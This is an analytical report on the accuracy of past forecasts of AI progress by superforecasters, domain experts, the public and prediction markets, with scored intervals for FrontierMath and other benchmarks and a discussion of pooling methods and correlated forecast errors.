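| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
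| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some of the superforecasters' error came from old information. Steinhardt points out that the 95th percentile of their first forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only slightly above the score Google's Minerva model reached in the summer of 2022. Their later forecasts were much higher. Their spending forecasts were also low. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their median forecast of $35 million for spending on a leading training run in 2024 with Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for 2023. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was $60 million.

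Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered energy, climate and weapons. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The pooled median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat a rule that assumes no change, but it did not beat a rule that extends the current trend. Individual participants beat neither rule. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict both well. The result therefore doesn't show that extending a trend works equally well for AI, where the trend can speed up.

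A later comparison does favour the trend. ForecastBench tests how accurately AI systems predict real events, compared with superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI's scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. LEAP's panelists expected AI to beat superforecasters later. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

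In 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the leading systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. This result does not show that AI beat the superforecasters, so the panel's forecasts have not yet been proven wrong. Good Judgment, which works with superforecasters commercially, rejects even the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* cites Metaculus contests in which professional forecasters still lead AI by a large margin.

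### LEAP's resolved forecasts

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, panelists forecast the highest score AI would reach by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The record shown to them was 19%. Murphy and colleagues report expert medians of 31%, 55% and 75%. Some panelists with low forecasts thought that the fastest progress was over, or that language models could not do creative mathematics.

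The record was 40.7% at the end of 2025 and, according to Todd, 94% by September 2026. Since a record can't fall, the experts' median forecast for 2030 was already too low with more than four years to go.

LEAP published the 25th and 75th percentiles of typical forecasts, which form a 50% interval. Metaculus asked the same question about 2025. At an early stage, when 15 people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the crowd's median was 65.7%. These are the scores, calculated from the published percentiles:

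| Forecasters | Deadline | 50% interval | Outcome | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 23.3% to 41.3% | 40.7% | 18 |
| LEAP public | 2025 | 20% to 35% | 40.7% | 38 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 52.0% to 78.5% | 40.7% | 72 |
| LEAP experts | 2027 | 38% to 70% | At least 94% | At least 128 |
| LEAP experts | 2030 | 51.6% to 93% | At least 94% | At least 45 |

The experts' interval for 2025 barely contained the outcome, and the Metaculus crowd was much too optimistic. The crowd's estimate later fell to 42.4%, with 22 people forecasting.

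The test also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A wrong answer key makes a correct solution count as a failure, so part of the later rise in scores may come from better marking. The correction doesn't affect scores from the 2025 deadline, because it came afterward.

The forecasts also underestimated progress in programming. LEAP's experts expected a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The survey closed on December 20, 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. One reader pointed out that the model had solved 5 of only 15 problems. The 95% Wilson interval for its underlying success rate is 15% to 58%. The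 forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the highest published score, but that score is weak evidence of the model's ability.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median for the end of the year was only 10% higher than that, with almost eight months left.

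### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The forecasts were furthest off on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

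The researchers had not been moving towards earlier dates. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the corresponding answer in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050. The 2016 respondents had given AI an even chance of proving and generating top theorems only after 50 years. Levermore's check in 2023 could not expose that error because nothing had happened yet, and a forecast that gives an event a low probability can seem calibrated for years and then suddenly fail.

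LEAP's experts did better, but not well. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), their median forecast gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his team was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half.

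Some low forecasts reflected the prize rules more than AI's abilities. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many panelists thought this made 2027 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. These forecasts therefore combine views about mathematics with views about how the question would be settled, and the two can't be separated using the published medians.

### Forecasts that held or were too fast

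Forecasters have not always been too slow. An online survey by AI Digest collected 421 people's predictions for 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* gives its dates as November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
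| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too high and three were too low. The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They also had more recent information than many other forecasters. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

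Forecasts about the wider economy have often been accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. LEAP's panelists typically expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%, a difference of less than a third of the standard deviation of the experts' pooled forecast. The exception is revenue, which superforecasters underestimated. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

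XPT's participants were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year, and experts' was 0.60 million, but the outcome was 0.01 million. This optimism makes a general dislike of bold forecasts an unlikely explanation for why the same people expected too little from AI.

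### Testing the corrections

Murphy and colleagues published two ranges for each deadline in LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts, which allows a direct comparison of two ways to calculate an interval. The first range is the middle half of the experts' central forecasts, which measures disagreement. The second runs from the typical expert's own 25th percentile to their 75th. For the end of 2025, the first range was 27.3% to 37.5% and the second was 23.3% to 41.3%.

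The intervals below are new calculations from those ranges, not results published by LEAP. They use the logarithm of the odds, so that no interval extends below 0% or above 100%, and assume normal distributions on that scale. They also assume 300 experts and 1,000 members of the public, and 200 experts instead of 300 would move the ends of the expert intervals by less than one point. All are 90% intervals centred on the group's median, with the interval score in brackets:

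| Method | Experts, 2025 (outcome 40.7%) | Public, 2025 (outcome 40.7%) | Experts, 2027 (at least 94%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for the group's central forecast | 30.1% to 31.9% (178) | 26.4% to 27.6% (263) | 52.4% to 57.6% (733) |
| Random-effects prediction interval, using stated uncertainty | 29.7% to 32.3% (171) | 26.4% to 27.6% (263) | 52.7% to 57.3% (738) |
| Random-effects prediction interval, using central forecasts only | 20.2% to 44.3% (24) | 14.4% to 44.9% (30) | 22.0% to 84.1% (260) |
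| Linear pool | 12.2% to 59.2% (47) | 9.8% to 55.7% (46) | 12.0% to 91.6% (127) |

The scores for 2027 are minimums, because the record may still rise.

The interval for the group's median forecast describes how much the median would change with a different sample of similar people. It is not a forecast of AI's score, which fell outside the interval every time, by 9, 13 and 36 points.

The ordinary random-effects calculation failed just as badly. It treats each expert as a source and the expert's own uncertainty as that source's standard error. If the experts' errors were independent, their central forecasts should have differed by at least as much as that uncertainty implies, but they differed by less in all three cases. The formula therefore estimates a between-source variance of zero and shrinks the pooled forecast's standard error as though the 300 experts had made independent measurements.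 The experts had seen much the same benchmark results, so their agreement was partly a shared error.

Random effects works better if the analyst ignores the stated uncertainty and treats all the variation among central forecasts as between-source variance. Strictly, the resulting range predicts what one more expert would forecast, so it need not contain the outcome. The range for 2025 contained the outcome and scored best because it was narrower than the linear pool. The range for 2027 missed by 10 points and scored twice as badly.

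The linear pool's interval contained the 2025 outcome for both groups and missed the 2027 outcome by 2.4 points. Its total score over the three columns is 220, compared with 314 for the spread of central forecasts and more than 1,100 for each of the narrow intervals. This supports using the linear pool for AI forecasts, but the evidence is thin because two of the columns share one outcome and all three concern one benchmark.

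Metaculus provides a partial check in the other direction, since its early crowd forecast too high a result. Its published percentiles describe the whole crowd's pooled distribution, without separating disagreement between forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Under the same assumptions, these percentiles imply a 90% interval of 30% to 89%, which contains the outcome of 40.7%. Pooled distributions this wide would therefore have contained the outcome despite moderate errors in either direction.

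Other resolved questions lack the numbers needed for the full comparison. The institute's summary of XPT gives the probability of each outcome but no percentiles for the AI questions. Its summaries give only medians for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and METR's horizon.

### Intervals that are too narrow and forecasts that are too slow

An interval can miss the outcome because it is too narrow or because its centre is in the wrong place. Over many forecasts, the average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Adding variance to a forecast widens it in both directions. This corrects overconfidence well, but it is an inefficient way to correct forecasts that consistently predict progress that is too slow, because it also widens them toward even slower progress.

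The linear pool's interval for 2027 starts at 12%, although AI had already scored 19% when the experts answered and the record could not fall. Starting it at 19% would improve the interval's score by 7 points. Widening it just enough to reach 94% would produce an interval from 9% to 94%, with a score of 85, and would include even more results that AI had already passed.

Moving the centre of the forecast does better. On the log-odds scale, AI's gain between the survey and the end of 2025 was 1.65 times what the experts had expected. In early 2026, an analyst could have multiplied the experts' expected gain by the end of 2027 by the same factor, which moves the central forecast from 55% to 78%. Keeping the pool's original spread on that scale gives a 90% interval of 29% to 97%, which scores 68 as long as the final record is no higher than 97%. This interval is narrower than the original and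 contains the 94% that the original missed.

This correction benefits from hindsight because it relies on one earlier error that happened to be in the right direction. The same adjustment would have made the 2016 survey less accurate. Levermore found that making its dates 1.5 times sooner raised its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29. The adjustment would also have moved the early Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath further from the outcome. An analyst can reasonably shift a panel's forecast if that panel has recently predicted progress that was too slow on similar questions, but should treat the size of the shift as uncertain and add that uncertainty after pooling, as with any other shared error.

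The 2021 forecast for MATH needed a wider spread and a centre 38 points higher. The outcome was so far into the tail that even a forecaster free to choose any width did not expect anything like it. The AI experts' 2022 forecast for MATH in 2024 had a smaller problem. Its median was close to Steinhardt's, and he criticised only the upper tail.

### How many separate tests the misses provide

Ten of the forecasts described here underestimated how fast AI would progress: two in Steinhardt's first round, four in XPT, and LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's horizon and the Millennium Prize problems. If the ten had been independent and equally likely to err in either direction, all of them would underestimate progress about once in a thousand cases.

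The ten errors were not independent. Improvements in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and later models that reason step by step raised scores in both mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that results on the AI Digest survey's benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because one underlying ability affects them all. If the ten errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent tests. The list also leaves out forecasts that were right or too fast.

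The same problem affects comparisons between groups. The product of the probabilities that XPT's experts gave to the four AI outcomes is 65 times the superforecasters' product. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. If all four outcomes came from a single surge in progress, the typical ratio for one question, about 3 to 1, would be a better guide. A ratio of 3 to 1 still favours the experts, but it is too small to justify ignoring the superforecasters.

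Coverage figures can mislead in the same way. Suppose a panel gives 90% intervals for 20 benchmarks and progress suddenly speeds up. Most of the intervals may miss that year, although intervals made the same way would have contained nearly every outcome in earlier years. Adding 20 more benchmarks to that year's survey would add little evidence about the panel.

Repeating the forecasts over several years would show more about their accuracy, especially in fields that advance for different reasons, such as robotics and mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It cautions that how to extend this scoring to long-range questions remains unsolved.
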